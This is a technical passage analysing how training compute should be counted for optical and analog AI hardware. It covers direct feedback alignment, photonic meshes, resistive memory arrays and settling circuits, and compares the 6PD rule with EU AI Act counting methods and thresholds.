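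In *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (2024), Wang, Müller and colleagues trained several kinds of network on ordinary chips connected to an optical processor. (The paper was first titled *Optical training of large-scale Transformers and deep neural networks*, and its lead author is not the Wang of the handwritten-digit experiment in the introduction.) They replaced backpropagation with direct feedback alignment, a method from Nøkland's *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2016).

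In backpropagation, each layer has to wait for an error signal from the layer after it. Direct feedback alignment sends the error at the output straight to every layer. One training step goes as follows:

1. A digital chip runs the model forward and works out the output error, e.
2. The machine multiplies e by a fixed matrix of random numbers, T. The result, s = Te, is the feedback signal.
3. At each layer, the chip multiplies s by the slope of the layer's activation function, the nonlinear step that follows the weights.
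4. The chip multiplies this signal by the layer's inputs to find how much to change each weight, and then updates the weights. It can do this for all layers at once.

Light performs only the second step, multiplying the error by the matrix T to produce the feedback signal. For example, if the error is (1, -1) and the rows of T are (0.3, -0.8), (1.1, 0.4) and (-0.5, 0.9), the feedback signal is (1.1, 0.7, -1.4). Backpropagation would use the transposed weights of the next layer instead of T.

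Random feedback can train a network because the weights adapt to it. At first T has no relation to the weights, but during training the weights change until the random signal points in roughly the same direction as the true gradient. Researchers call this alignment.

*LightOn Optical Processing Unit* (Brossollet, Cappelli and colleagues, 2021) describes the optical processor, a commercial device from the French company LightOn. A laser illuminates a panel of tiny mirrors that displays the error. The light then crosses a scattering material and reaches a camera. Every camera pixel receives some light from every mirror, in proportions that depend on the material's microscopic structure, so the material acts as the random matrix.

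A mirror can only be on or off, so the digital chip first rounds each element of the error to -1, 0 or 1, and the panel shows the positive and negative parts separately. The camera records brightness, which is not proportional to the light field, so it takes two exposures of each part, one alone and one combined with a fixed reference pattern. One multiplication by T therefore takes four passes of light.

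### Results against ordinary backpropagation

For the transformers, Wang and colleagues combined the method with ordinary backpropagation on digital chips. Light delivered a signal to the end of each block of layers except the last, which received its exact gradient digitally. The digital chips then did backpropagation inside each block. In the language model, about 330 million of the 1.07 billion parameters received the optical signal directly.

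| Model and task | Parameters | Time with light | Time with backpropagation | Result with light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language transformer, film dialogue | 1.07 billion | about 20 hours | about 2 hours | slower learning, weak text |
| Vision transformer, climate projection | 134 million | about 13 hours | 53 minutes | similar errors |
| Diffusion transformer, handwritten digits | 129 million | 46.9 hours | 6.7 hours | readable digits, slightly higher loss |
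| Diffusion transformer, cat and dog faces | 129 million | 14.2 hours | 2.1 hours | recognizable faces, visible artifacts |

The language model is large, but the experiment was small. The training text had about 1.2 million tokens, and the model's context was only 24 tokens. Longer contexts would have required more optical projections, and training already took ten times as long as with backpropagation.

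Wang and colleagues also trained a simpler, fully connected network of 1.3 billion parameters on the climate data, and the optical method clearly beat backpropagation. This is weak evidence for the optical method because the team had chosen the training settings to suit it and used the same settings for backpropagation.

The optical method was faster only in timing tests on random data. With 96 layers of 3,080 neurons, it took 13.09 milliseconds per sample, compared with 13.39 for backpropagation, and it remained faster in networks of up to 2.7 billion parameters. These tests timed a fixed number of steps and did not measure how good a model those steps would produce.

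### The stated speed

Wang and colleagues give the processor's maximum speed as 1,500 trillion operations per second, at under 30 watts. The panel has 912 × 1,140 mirrors, so the error can have m = 1,039,680 elements, and the camera's 2,048 × 1,088 pixels give n = 2,228,224 results. One pass is then equivalent to

n(2m - 1) ≈ 4.6×10^12 operations.

At 340 passes per second, this comes to about 1.6×10^15 operations per second, which agrees with the stated speed. The paper gives 4.6×10^9 operations per pass, which is evidently a misprint. Brossollet and colleagues list the same speed beside a rate of 1,900 calculations per second. With full-size matrices, that rate would give almost six times the listed speed, so it presumably refers to smaller ones.

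Each projection takes four passes, so the processor's useful speed at full size is lower than the maximum, equivalent to about 4×10^14 operations per second. In the language experiment, the matrix was only 2,040 by 2,040, and the stated speed fell to 6.03 billion operations per second, about 1/250,000 of the maximum. A multiply-accumulate seems to count as one operation in that figure, whereas it counts as two in the maximum.

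The European Commission's hardware-based method can greatly overstate the number of optical operations. A developer that entered the maximum speed for this 20-hour run and guessed 50 percent utilisation would report 5.4×10^19, more than 100,000 times the total of about 4.3×10^14 at the speed reached in the experiment.

Optical operations were a tiny share of the language run by any of these counts. For each token, multiplying by T is equivalent to 2 × 2,040² operations, or about 8.3 million. The forward pass and the weight gradients alone take about 4P operations, or 4.3 billion, all done on digital chips, so the optical share was less than 0.2 percent. Omitting it would cause an error well within the Commission's 30 percent margin.

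### Multiplying by a matrix that nobody stored

The 1,500 trillion figure is based on multiplications by the entries of T, which nobody chose, measured or wrote down. At full size, T has about 2.3×10^12 entries, which would take up 4.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Brossollet and colleagues compare the scattering material to "a large read-only memory", but reading an entry requires a separate measurement. The training method doesn't require the entries to be known, only to stay nearly constant.

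There is a good case for counting multiplication by such a matrix, because the processor's output goes into the weight updates, which is the Commission's criterion for what to include. The case rests on how the developer uses the light, not on what happens inside the material, since a frosted window transforms light in the same way and nobody would call that computation.

The size of the count is harder to defend. Because the error contains only -1, 0 and 1, a digital chip would need no multiplications for this step. In the small example above, it could subtract the second column of T from the first. Removing the multiplications at least halves the count, and zeros in the error reduce it further.

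Wang and colleagues compare training methods by elapsed time rather than operations, and call FLOPs "ambiguous or inapplicable" for the optical part. A developer could cite this to support counting only digital operations. But in the same paper they convert the processor's work into equivalent operations to state its speed, and their caveats about that figure concern comparisons with electronic chips.

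### Why 6PD does not fit

Pure direct feedback alignment skips carrying the error back through the layers, a step that accounts for one-third of the operations in the 6PD rule. Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation*, put the remaining compute at 4PD. The random projection adds only 2d² operations per token, where d is the model's width, because all layers can share one projection.

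This changes the count even on ordinary GPUs. Suppose the 6PD rule gives 1.2×10^25 operations for a planned run. With pure direct feedback alignment, the digital chips would do about 8×10^24, which is below the EU threshold. The equivalent-operation count would be almost the same, since it covers the calculation the developer actually did, which did not include backpropagation. The developer should therefore use the Commission's general formula instead of 6PD. In the version for transformers, which uses backpropagation inside each block, the total is between 4PD and 6PD.

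The 2022 evidence suggests that a developer would gain little by switching from backpropagation to direct feedback alignment to stay under a threshold. Filipovich and colleagues trained language models of 57 million to 509 million parameters on 30 billion tokens. Direct feedback alignment reached a worse loss than backpropagation for the same compute, and the gap grew with scale. It still did worse when they counted only the 2PD operations of the forward pass, as if a coprocessor did everything else without adding to the total. A developer using direct feedback alignment would therefore need more digital operations to match a model trained by backpropagation.

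Later methods may weaken this result. In *Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Jacobian Alignment Guarantees*, Caillon and colleagues report closing much of the gap by choosing the feedback more carefully and adding an occasional step of true backpropagation. Such a run would mix steps that use different amounts of compute, so no single multiple of PD would give its exact total.

### Backpropagation with light

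Other researchers have kept backpropagation but performed it optically. In *Experimentally realized in situ backpropagation for deep learning in photonic neural networks*, Pai, Sun and colleagues (2023) used a silicon chip with a mesh of interferometers. Each interferometer splits light between two paths and recombines it, and small heaters adjust the delay on each path. Together the delays determine which matrix the mesh applies to the incoming light, so training adjusts them in place of weights.

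The gradient comes from three passes. Light carrying the data travels forward through the mesh, and light carrying the error travels backward. Then the chip sends a combination of the two forward. At each heater, the system measures the power p in each pass and computes

gradient = (p_combined - p_forward - p_backward) / 2.

When two light waves overlap, their combined power differs from the sum of their separate powers, and the difference contains the product of the two waves. The computer would otherwise have to calculate this product.

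The network had three layers with four inputs and four outputs each, and the team reused one small mesh for all three. It learned from 200 training examples to sort points on a plane into two classes. Its accuracy on test points was 96 percent for one data set and 94 percent for another. The second figure rose to 98 percent when the team replaced the measured phases of the light with calculated ones. According to Pai and colleagues' 2022 preprint, a run could take up to 31 hours, mostly because a camera had to move from one part of the chip to the next. The team tested a 64-port version only in simulation.

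Pai and colleagues write that light performs N² operations and the computer performs N, for the activation functions and their slopes. This somewhat understates the computer's share. In the training experiments, the computer also subtracted the power readings for every heater and updated every setting, and the number of heaters grows roughly with N². The team proposed doing the subtraction in analog circuitry and tested parts of that scheme.

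The 6PD rule fits this machine better than it fits direct feedback alignment, because the forward signal, the backward signal and the gradient measurement correspond to the rule's three parts. But the light waves have amplitude and phase, so the mesh multiplies complex numbers. A digital chip needs eight real operations for a complex multiply-accumulate, compared with two for a real one. A count of equivalent digital operations could therefore be 8N² per pass instead of 2N², even though the finished network is no more capable.

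*Fully forward mode training for optical neural networks* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train optical networks without sending light backward. As Tsinghua University explains, the method uses the symmetry of the optical system and reciprocity, the principle that light travels between two points equally well in either direction. In a suitable system, an error signal sent in at the front can therefore replace one sent in from the back. Most of the training calculation takes place in the optics, and the team trained networks with millions of parameters. "Fully forward" describes the direction of the light, but the system still has to produce a gradient, so counting only the 2PD of an ordinary forward pass would be wrong.

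The most important recent result comes from Nokia Bell Labs, where Ashtiani, Idjadi and Kim put both the forward and the backward calculation on one chip. They described it in *Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end on-chip backpropagation training* (2025), which Nature published in 2026 as *Integrated Photonic Neural Network with On-Chip Backpropagation Training*. The chip produces the activation function's slope with a light modulator and an amplifier, whereas earlier integrated systems needed a digital computer for this. A microcontroller still applies the final activation function and calculates the loss.

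The chip learned two classification tasks about as well as an ideal digital model, and training on the chip compensated for manufacturing flaws. It has two inputs, eight hidden neurons and one output, which makes 24 weights. The 6PD rule gives 144 operations per training example. Ashtiani and colleagues say that a general photonic processor able to compete with GPUs "seems to be a distant goal".

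### Optical machines that only run models

Many reports of optical AI concern digitally trained models. *Metadevices that compute* (2026), a review, describes the usual procedure, in which engineers train a software model of the optical device and then transfer the resulting settings to the hardware. All training operations in such a project are digital, and the developer has to count them in full.

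*High-capacity computing with self-rectification nonlinear optical neural processor* (2026) assigns between 81.8 and 99.5 percent of the computation to optics in its designs for an image classifier and a GPT-style language model. But it demonstrates both using a model of the optical hardware that includes its errors. The percentages describe how a finished machine would divide the work, so subtracting them from the training compute would be a mistake.

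Machines that only run models can still add to the total if they generate non-public synthetic training data. If an optical machine generated 50 trillion tokens of this data with a 100-billion-parameter model, the generation alone would add 10^25 equivalent operations.

### A lens and the choice of digital algorithm

An equivalent-operation count depends on which digital method is used for comparison. A lens, for example, produces the Fourier transform of a pattern of light, which describes the pattern as a sum of waves, in a single pass. If the pattern is flat and stands one focal length in front of the lens, its Fourier transform appears one focal length behind the lens.

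A digital chip can calculate the same transform in several ways. For an image of 1,024 by 1,024 points, N is 1,048,576, and the operations (here additions and multiplications of complex numbers) are roughly as follows:

| Digital method | Operations |
|---|---|
| Multiply by the full N by N matrix (2N²) | 2.2×10^12 |
| Transform each row directly, then each column | 4.3×10^9 |
| Fast Fourier transform (1.5 N log₂ N) | 3.1×10^7 |

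If 2,000 lenses each transformed 1,000 images per second for 30 days, the total would be 1.1×10^25 operations by the full-matrix method and 1.6×10^20 by the fast Fourier transform. The highest count is about 70,000 times the lowest. All three methods produce the same transformed images apart from rounding, so mathematics alone is not a sufficient basis for choosing between them.

The fast method is the more sensible comparison, because no competent programmer would use the full matrix. Under this rule, though, a faster algorithm discovered later could lower the count for a finished run. A regulator could avoid that by fixing the list of methods in advance.

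For most of the arithmetic in training, 2N² remains the natural count, because the weights of a neural network have no regular pattern that a programmer could exploit and a chip has to use each weight at least once. A programmable mesh can be set to a matrix with or without such a pattern. As a test, Pai and colleagues set theirs to a four-point Fourier transform, which takes 32 complex operations to calculate directly but only eight additions by the fast method. The light crosses the same interferometers whatever the settings.

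Direct feedback alignment is a harder case. There is no shortcut for multiplying by the particular matrix inside the scattering material, but the method needs only a suitable random matrix, and a chip can apply some random-looking matrices in about N log N steps. If one of these trained the network equally well, a digital designer could replace a full-size optical pass of 4.6×10^12 operations with fewer than 10^8 digital operations. It is debatable whether this would count as the same calculation, since it would serve the same purpose but produce different numbers.

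### How many processors a large run would need

To supply 4×10^24 equivalent operations in 30 days, a developer would need about 1,000 LightOn optical processors running at 1.5×10^15 operations per second, since each would supply 3.9×10^21. The same job would take about 3,100 Nvidia H100 chips at the peak speed and 50 percent utilisation that the Commission assumes in its example. Counting four passes per projection raises the number of optical processors to about 4,000. At the speed of the language experiment, the developer would need roughly 250 million optical processors.

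Nobody would have a reason to build a machine that matches even the lowest of these figures. The processor can multiply only by its fixed random matrix, and direct feedback alignment needs very little of that multiplication. By the formulas of Filipovich and colleagues, this random projection makes up 1/(24 × the number of layers) of the training operations. If a 100-layer model took 10^25 operations to train, about 4×10^21 of them would be optical, which a single processor could nominally perform in a month. For 4×10^24 operations to be optical, the whole run would need about 10^28, a hundred times the US thresholds.

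Optics can take over a large share of the arithmetic only if they can multiply by the model's own weights. Pai and colleagues mention commercial meshes with 64 inputs and 64 outputs, used so far for running models. If each mesh completed a billion matrix-vector multiplications per second, a rate that Brossollet and colleagues consider typical of integrated photonics, a developer would need about 190,000 meshes to perform 4×10^24 operations in a month. Together they would hold fewer than 800 million weights at a time. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the developer would have to reload the meshes continually, and the time spent resetting them would increase the number needed.

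## Analog circuits used in training

Electronic memory arrays could perform more of the training computation than the optical devices described so far, because they store the model's own weights and can change them in place. If an array performs the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update, almost all the arithmetic covered by the 6PD rule no longer happens on digital chips. The update is the hardest of these steps to count, since it changes millions of weights without producing a numerical output. Operations are even harder to count in circuits that learn by settling into equilibrium, because even their forward pass has no fixed operation count.

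### Three steps in one array

Gokmen and Vlasov (2016), in *Acceleration of Deep Neural Network Training with Resistive Cross-Point Devices*, set out the basic design. For every training example, the array that stores a layer's weights W goes through three steps:

1. **Forward.** Drivers apply the inputs x to the rows as voltage pulses, and converters read the products Wx from the columns.
2. **Backward.** Drivers apply the error signal g to the columns, and converters read Wᵀg from the rows.
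3. **Update.** Drivers send pulses for x along the rows and pulses for g along the columns at the same time. Each device changes its conductance according to the pulses that meet there.

Suppose one device receives an input of 0.6 and an error of 0.5. In each of ten time slots, the row driver sends a pulse with probability 0.6 and the column driver sends one with probability 0.5. A single pulse is too weak to affect the device, but two at once change its conductance by one small step. On average the pulses coincide in 10 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3 slots, so the conductance changes by about three steps, in proportion to the product of the input and the error. The polarity of the pulses determines the direction of the change.

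All the devices respond together, so a large array takes no longer to update than a small one. Gokmen and Vlasov simulated a network of about 235,000 weights that recognizes handwritten digits. Ten time slots were enough to match the 2.0 percent error of ordinary training. *In situ Parallel Training of Analog Neural Network Using Electrochemical Random-Access Memory* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports parallel updates on a physical array of only nine weights.

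### Counting an update with no output

On a digital chip, the update is the weight-gradient part of the 6PD rule, an outer product of x and g that takes 2N² operations for an N by N matrix. The array does the same job with a few pulses per wire. For a 4,096 by 4,096 array and ten time slots, the possible counts are:

| What one counts | Number per update |
|---|---|
| Equivalent multiplications and additions | 33,554,432 |
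| Chances for two pulses to coincide | 167,772,160 |
| Values sent into the array | 8,192 |
| Values read out | 0 |

A conversion count that includes only outputs would therefore omit the update. The number of possible coincidences exceeds the equivalent-operation count, but it depends on how many time slots the engineers choose and little on the size of the calculation.

The update is also hard to fit under the broad reading of the EU AI Act. That reading covers analog steps that begin and end in floating point, but the update begins with floating-point values and ends with a changed conductance. One could treat the update and the next forward pass as a single operation, since the forward pass ends in a stored number, but that seems a little forced. The European Commission's guidelines better support counting the update because they include computation that directly contributes to parameter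 updates, and the pulses are the parameter update.

Published speeds can understate the number of operations in an analog weight update. Gokmen and Vlasov rate their proposed 4,096 by 4,096 unit at 419 trillion operations per second for the forward and backward steps and 839 trillion updates per second for the update. The first figure counts two operations per weight, but the second counts one. At the usual two operations per weight, the update runs at 1,678 trillion operations per second, so a developer who used the published figure in the Commission's hardware-based formula would count only half of the update's operations.

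### Asymmetric devices and Tiki-Taka

The 2016 design needs devices whose conductance rises and falls in equal steps, to within about 5 percent. Few materials behave this way. If each upward pulse raises the weight by 0.8 units and each downward pulse lowers it by 1.2, ten pulses in each direction lower the weight by 4 units instead of leaving it unchanged.

Gokmen and Haensch (2019), in *Algorithm for Training Neural Networks on Resistive Device Arrays*, worked out what this does to training. Ordinary gradient descent changes a weight w by -ηΔw, where Δw is the gradient and η the learning rate. On an asymmetric device the change becomes

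-ηΔw · F(w) - η|Δw| · G(w).

F depends on the average size of the up and down steps, and G depends on the difference between them. F only changes the learning rate. The term with G causes the problem, because |Δw| is positive whatever the sign of the gradient. Random variation between training examples therefore keeps pushing the weight toward the conductance at which up and down steps are equal, even if the best value lies elsewhere.

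The Tiki-Taka algorithm compensates for asymmetric devices by giving each layer two arrays. Array A collects the gradients, and array C slowly learns the weights from A. After the usual forward, backward and update steps, the machine reads one column of A and uses it to update the matching column of C. In simulations with highly asymmetric devices, the error on handwritten digits was about 15 percent with ordinary training and about 2 percent with Tiki-Taka, the same as with floating-point training. For a small image network of a different type, Tiki-Taka reduced the error from about 8 percent to 1.0 percent, compared with 0.8 percent in floating point.

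Gokmen and Haensch estimate that the two extra steps make training take two-thirds longer, or about 15 percent longer if the machine does them only after every fifth example. The number of operations they add is debatable. If each of the five steps counts as a full matrix operation, an example takes 10N² operations instead of 6N². But a digital chip needs no arithmetic to read a column and only about 2N operations to add it to another, which gives 6N² + 2N. The lower figure seems right, because most of the wires carry zeros during the extra steps. Reporting the higher figure would overstate the layer's compute by two-thirds, far outside the Commission's 30 percent margin.

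Later versions change the hardware again. *Neural Network Training with Asymmetric Crosspoint Elements* (2022) describes a variant of Tiki-Taka that halves the hardware needed in simulation. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* uses more hardware, spreading a weight matrix over several arrays to compensate for devices with few distinct conductance levels. Counting every array separately would increase such a model's training-compute total without giving it any more parameters.

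### How much of the update stays digital

The second version of Tiki-Taka filters the collected gradients digitally. It also needs a stored reference value for each device that marks where up and down steps are equal. *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training* (Rasch, Carta and colleagues, 2024) reports that reference errors of 5 percent of the conductance range noticeably hurt training, and programming one common type of device typically introduces errors of 5 to 10 percent.

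Rasch and colleagues proposed two corrections. The first periodically reverses the sign of the incoming gradients, so that a constant error in the reference largely cancels out, and it tolerates errors of up to about 25 percent. The second, called AGAD, estimates the reference digitally during training, so errors in a stored reference no longer matter. Both came close to floating-point accuracy in simulations of three networks with 77,000 to 235,000 parameters. A brief simulation of a 4.3-million-parameter vision transformer showed the same pattern.

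An older approach keeps the gradients out of the arrays altogether. Nandakumar, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed-Precision Deep Learning Based on Computational Memory*, calculated and added them up digitally, and sent pulses to the array only when a weight's accumulated change was large enough. From the formulas that Rasch and colleagues give, one training example and a 512 by 512 matrix require the following digital work for the update:

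| Method | Digital operations | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Pulses applied directly to the weights | 1,024 | 31 ns |
| Tiki-Taka version 2, with or without sign reversal | 1,536 | 56 ns |
| AGAD | 2,560 | 62 ns |
| Mixed precision | 524,800 | 3,025 ns |

The update takes about as many digital operations under mixed precision as it would on an all-digital chip. Leaving aside the small steps between layers, a digital-only count would therefore include a third of the layer's 6N² operations under mixed precision, but less than 0.2 percent under AGAD. Two developers could train the same model on similar arrays and report digital-only counts that differ by a factor of several hundred only because they handle gradients differently, while their equivalent-operation counts would be nearly the same.

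### A simulated transformer with 124 million parameters

The largest analog training result so far uses mixed precision. In *Making Analog Training Scale*, Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) simulated training language models with 6.8 million to 123.6 million parameters on web text. They based the simulated devices on measurements of electrochemical memory. Analog arrays handle the forward and backward multiplications, while digital circuits handle attention, weight gradients and the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes.

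They kept the weight gradients digital because these are sums of large numbers that nearly cancel. If one example contributes +10.0 and another -9.9, the sum is 0.1, and a 1 percent rounding error in either number is about as large as that sum. In a digital test, Wu and colleagues stored weights or activations in 8 bits with almost no loss of quality, but training deteriorated badly when they stored the gradients in 8 bits.

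The largest model went through 5,028 updates of 491,520 tokens each. That comes to about 2.1×10^18 operations by the study's compute formula, which includes attention. Digital chips did all of them in the simulation, but on a physical machine of this design, the arrays would do about 1.2×10^18 and digital chips the remaining 0.9×10^18.

At every size, the analog model had a higher loss than a digital model with the same training schedule, though both improved at nearly the same rate as they grew. At about 30 million parameters, the analog model's loss was 4.87 and the digital model's was 4.55. The trend that Wu and colleagues fitted to their digital models implies that a digital model could reach 4.87 with about a quarter fewer parameters. It would need only a little over half the compute, because Wu and colleagues increased the training data in proportion to model size. The equivalent-operation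 count therefore somewhat overstates what the analog model can do. On the same schedule, the earlier mixed-precision recipe ended at a loss of 10.83, which is no better than guessing at random among the model's 50,257 tokens.

Noise and limited range can also force an array to repeat a multiplication. When an output is too large for its converter, the controller in this design halves the input and tries again until the result fits. Three attempts take three passes through the array and triple the number of conversions, but they yield only one useful product, which the equivalent-operation count should include once. A developer could not predict the conversion count exactly before training because the number of retries depends on the data. Wu and colleagues reduced retries by matching the converters' range to the width of each layer.

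### Circuits that learn by settling

Analog memory arrays perform the same sequence of matrix operations as a digital chip, but some other analog circuits have no such sequence. If an engineer fixes the voltages at some points of a resistor network, the remaining points settle at the voltages that minimize the power lost as heat. These settled voltages can serve as the network's output.

Scellier and Bengio (2017), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, showed how to train such systems. The system first settles freely into the state that minimizes its energy E. It then settles again with a small extra term, βL, added to the energy, where L is the loss and β a small number. This nudges the outputs toward the right answer. For each adjustable parameter θ, the gradient is approximately

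(1/β) × (∂E/∂θ in the nudged state - ∂E/∂θ in the free state),

and the approximation becomes exact as β approaches zero. No separate backward calculation is necessary, because the nudge spreads through the system as it settles. Scellier and Bengio trained networks with up to three hidden layers on handwritten digits. According to *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026), researchers have proved the method equivalent to a form of backpropagation for recurrent networks.

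Coupled learning is a close relative that sets the output voltage slightly nearer its target. Take three resistors in a row, each with a conductance of 1. They connect an input at 6 volts to a hidden point, the hidden point to the output, and the output to ground at 0 volts. Left alone, the hidden point settles at 4 volts and the output at 2. The target is 3 volts, so the trainer holds the output at 2.2, and the hidden point moves to 4.1. Each resistor then changes its conductance by

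-γ × (nudged voltage drop² - free voltage drop²).

With a learning rate γ of 0.1, the results are:

| Resistor | Free drop | Nudged drop | New conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to hidden point | 2.0 V | 1.9 V | 1.039 |
| Hidden point to output | 2.0 V | 1.9 V | 1.039 |
| Output to ground | 2.0 V | 2.2 V | 0.916 |

The output now settles at about 2.17 volts, closer to the target, and repeating the procedure brings it closer still. The resistor next to the input responded only to the change in voltage across it and received no error signal of its own.

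In *Demonstration of Decentralized, Physics-Driven Learning* (2021), Dillavou, Stern and colleagues built a physical network on this principle. They used two copies of the circuit, one free and one nudged, so that each adjustable resistor could compare its two voltage drops locally, without a processor. Networks of such resistors can learn only linear functions. In *Machine Learning Without a Processor* (2024), Dillavou and colleagues replaced the resistors with transistors. Their network of 16 connection points and 32 transistors learned nonlinear tasks such as XOR, where the output is on only when exactly one of two inputs is on.

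Larger transistor networks exist only in simulation. *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits* (Pandey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated network of 1,247 transistors that correctly classified 98.1 percent of small images of handwritten digits, compared with about 96 percent for linear digital methods. Accuracy was 96.9 percent after retraining with noise and device variation. The largest simulated network in the paper, with 13,664 transistors, generated simple sentences about quantum mechanics from a vocabulary of 122 tokens.

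### Why settling has no single equivalent count

An equivalent-operation count requires a digital calculation to compare with, and a settling circuit does not determine which one to use. Even the three-resistor network allows several. With equal conductances, a programmer can divide 6 by 3 to get the output voltage and double it to get the hidden one, which takes two operations. A more general method starts both voltages at zero and repeatedly sets each to the average of its neighbors, using three operations per round. Both voltages are within 0.01 volts of the answer after five rounds (15 operations) and within a millionth of a volt after 11 rounds (33 operations).

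Digital methods for computing a lens's Fourier transform finish after a known number of steps. For a settling circuit, the number of steps also depends on how accurate someone decides the digital answer must be. The circuit's noise suggests a sensible limit on accuracy, but this limit varies between devices.

The choice of method matters much more in large networks. For a square grid of a million points, standard elimination on the full set of equations takes about 7×10^17 operations, while a method that exploits the grid's layout takes roughly 10^10. Over 10 million training steps, with two settlings per step, the totals are about 1.3×10^25 and 2×10^17. The first total is above the EU threshold and the second is far below it, though both are for the same grid, which has only about two million adjustable resistors.

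When a circuit contains transistors, the number of steps needed to simulate it also depends on the simulation method. A simulator has to guess the voltages, approximate each transistor's behavior near that guess, solve the resulting equations and repeat until the answer stops changing. Pandey and colleagues calculated only the final equilibrium of each circuit, using a solver designed for sparse networks. Following the voltages through time as the circuit settled would have taken many more steps to reach the same end state.

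A developer could still apply 6PD by treating every transistor as a parameter. For the 13,664-transistor language network, which was trained for about 631,000 steps, this gives 5×10^10 operations. This is usable as a convention but isn't an equivalent count, because a settling circuit does not perform the three matrix steps behind the factor of 6. The Commission's general formula has the same difficulty, since it requires the number of operations in a full pass.

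The other counts are easier to define but not very informative. In a network that adjusts itself, digital circuits might only prepare the inputs and calculate how far to nudge each output. Their workload depends on the number of inputs and outputs, so it would stay the same even if the network between them grew a thousandfold.

### How far analog systems are from the thresholds

Wu and colleagues surveyed studies in which analog arrays hold all of a network's weight matrices. The largest of these networks trained on physical hardware had about 205,000 weights and used a standard training set of 50,000 small images. By the 6PD rule, one pass through the images takes about 6×10^10 equivalent operations. A thousand passes would take about 6×10^13, less than a hundred-billionth of the EU threshold. External computers or laboratory instruments often do part of the work in such experiments, so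 the analog circuits may perform fewer operations than this total.

The simulated 124-million-parameter model comes closer, but its 2.1×10^18 operations are still nearly five million times below 10^25 and about 47,000 times below the Commission's 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models. Settling circuits have no unique operation count, but this makes no practical difference yet. If a simulator used a million operations for every transistor at every training step, the total for the language network of Pandey and colleagues would be only about 9×10^15 operations.

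The gap looks much easier to close with proposed hardware. The 4,096 by 4,096 unit that Gokmen and Vlasov proposed would complete all three steps in 180 nanoseconds, equivalent to 5.6×10^14 operations per second. About 6,900 of these units running continuously would pass 10^25 operations in 30 days and hold about 116 billion weights. Gokmen and Vlasov envisaged 50 to 100 units per chip, so the machine might need only 70 to 140 chips.

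That estimate leaves out attention and assumes that the devices are nearly symmetric and survive the training. In a small image-recognition network, Rasch and colleagues found that the busiest gradient-collecting device received between 0.5 and 4 pulses per example. The hypothetical run would process about 14 trillion tokens, so at the same rate per token, its busiest devices would have to withstand between 7 trillion and 60 trillion pulses.

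## The same hybrid training run counted under each rule

Analog and optical training is still far too small to test any threshold, so this section compares the rules by applying them to two hypothetical runs. No company is known to be planning either run. The figures for both come from the 6PD rule, which leaves out attention.

### A run just above the EU threshold

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The equivalent-operation count is 6 × 2×10^11 × 10^13 = 1.2×10^25. The forward pass, the activation gradients and the weight gradients each account for 4×10^24 operations. An optical machine computes all the activation gradients by multiplying the error signals by the model's transposed weights, and GPUs do everything else.

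The digital-only count is then 8×10^24, below the EU threshold of 10^25, while the equivalent-operation count is above it. Adding the optical machine's output conversions to the digital count would not bring it over the threshold. With devices 4,096 wide, there would be about 5×10^20 conversions, less than a hundredth of a percent of the digital operations.

The European Commission's 30 percent margin around 8×10^24 extends up to 1.04×10^25, so a developer reporting that number could still be over the threshold if its estimate were as rough as the margin allows. The whole range is below 10^25 only if the reported number is less than 7.7×10^24. The margin around 1.2×10^25 extends down to 8.4×10^24. Neither count is within 30 percent of the other, so the developer has to decide what to count before it can use the margin.

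Under the Commission's hardware-based method, the result depends on the peak speed the developer assigns to the optical machine. At least one manufacturer publishes a figure that would fit the formula. *a new kind of computer*, a page from the photonic chip maker Lightmatter, lists its processor's speed as 65.5 trillion "Adaptive Block Floating-Point 16-bit" operations per second. In block floating point, a group of numbers shares one exponent. About 7,100 of these processors running at full speed for 100 days would supply the 4×10^24 operations, and a developer that used the published speed would report 1.2×10^25 in total.

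The label also makes it awkward for a developer using such a processor to argue that the work involves no floating-point numbers. It suggests that the inputs and outputs are in floating point, which is what the broad reading of the AI Act requires. The label isn't decisive, though, because a sales description doesn't determine what a statute means and the light itself carries no exponent.

### Moving all the matrix work to analog arrays

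Now suppose analog arrays do the forward pass, the activation gradients and the weight updates. The equivalent-operation count stays at 1.2×10^25, but the digital-only count becomes much smaller and harder to estimate.

*Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) counted the operations in training one layer of BERT, an early transformer. Matrix multiplications made up 99.80 percent, normalization steps 0.17 percent, and simple steps such as activation functions 0.03 percent. If the same shares held here, digital chips would execute 0.2 percent of the 1.2×10^25 operations, or 2.4×10^22.

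That estimate is rough. The BERT layer was 1,024 wide and handled 512 tokens at a time. In a much wider model, most of the small steps would make up a smaller share, but a longer context would increase the work of normalizing attention scores. Analog designers sometimes assume far less digital work. Gokmen and Vlasov budget 51 billion digital operations per second for an array that produces 4,096 numbers every 80 nanoseconds, or one operation per number. For this run, that comes to about 10^21 digital operations.

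The largest uncertainty is attention, whose matrix products are part of the 99.80 percent. An array that stores fixed weights is poorly suited to these products because both factors change with every input. If the model has 100 layers, it is about 12,900 wide, and with a context of 8,192 tokens attention would add about 5 percent to the 6PD count. Leaving attention on digital chips would raise the digital-only count to roughly 6.6×10^23. Optical hardware might eventually handle attention too. *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a design that can multiply two changing inputs, though it is projected to be only half as energy-efficient at this as at multiplying by fixed weights.

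The conversion count is easier to calculate. The model fills about 11,900 arrays of 4,096 by 4,096, and each outputs 4,096 numbers per token in the forward pass and another 4,096 in the backward pass. Over 10 trillion tokens, this makes 9.8×10^20 output conversions. Counting inputs doubles the figure. If the arrays also update their weights after every token, the values sent in for those updates bring the total to 2.9×10^21.

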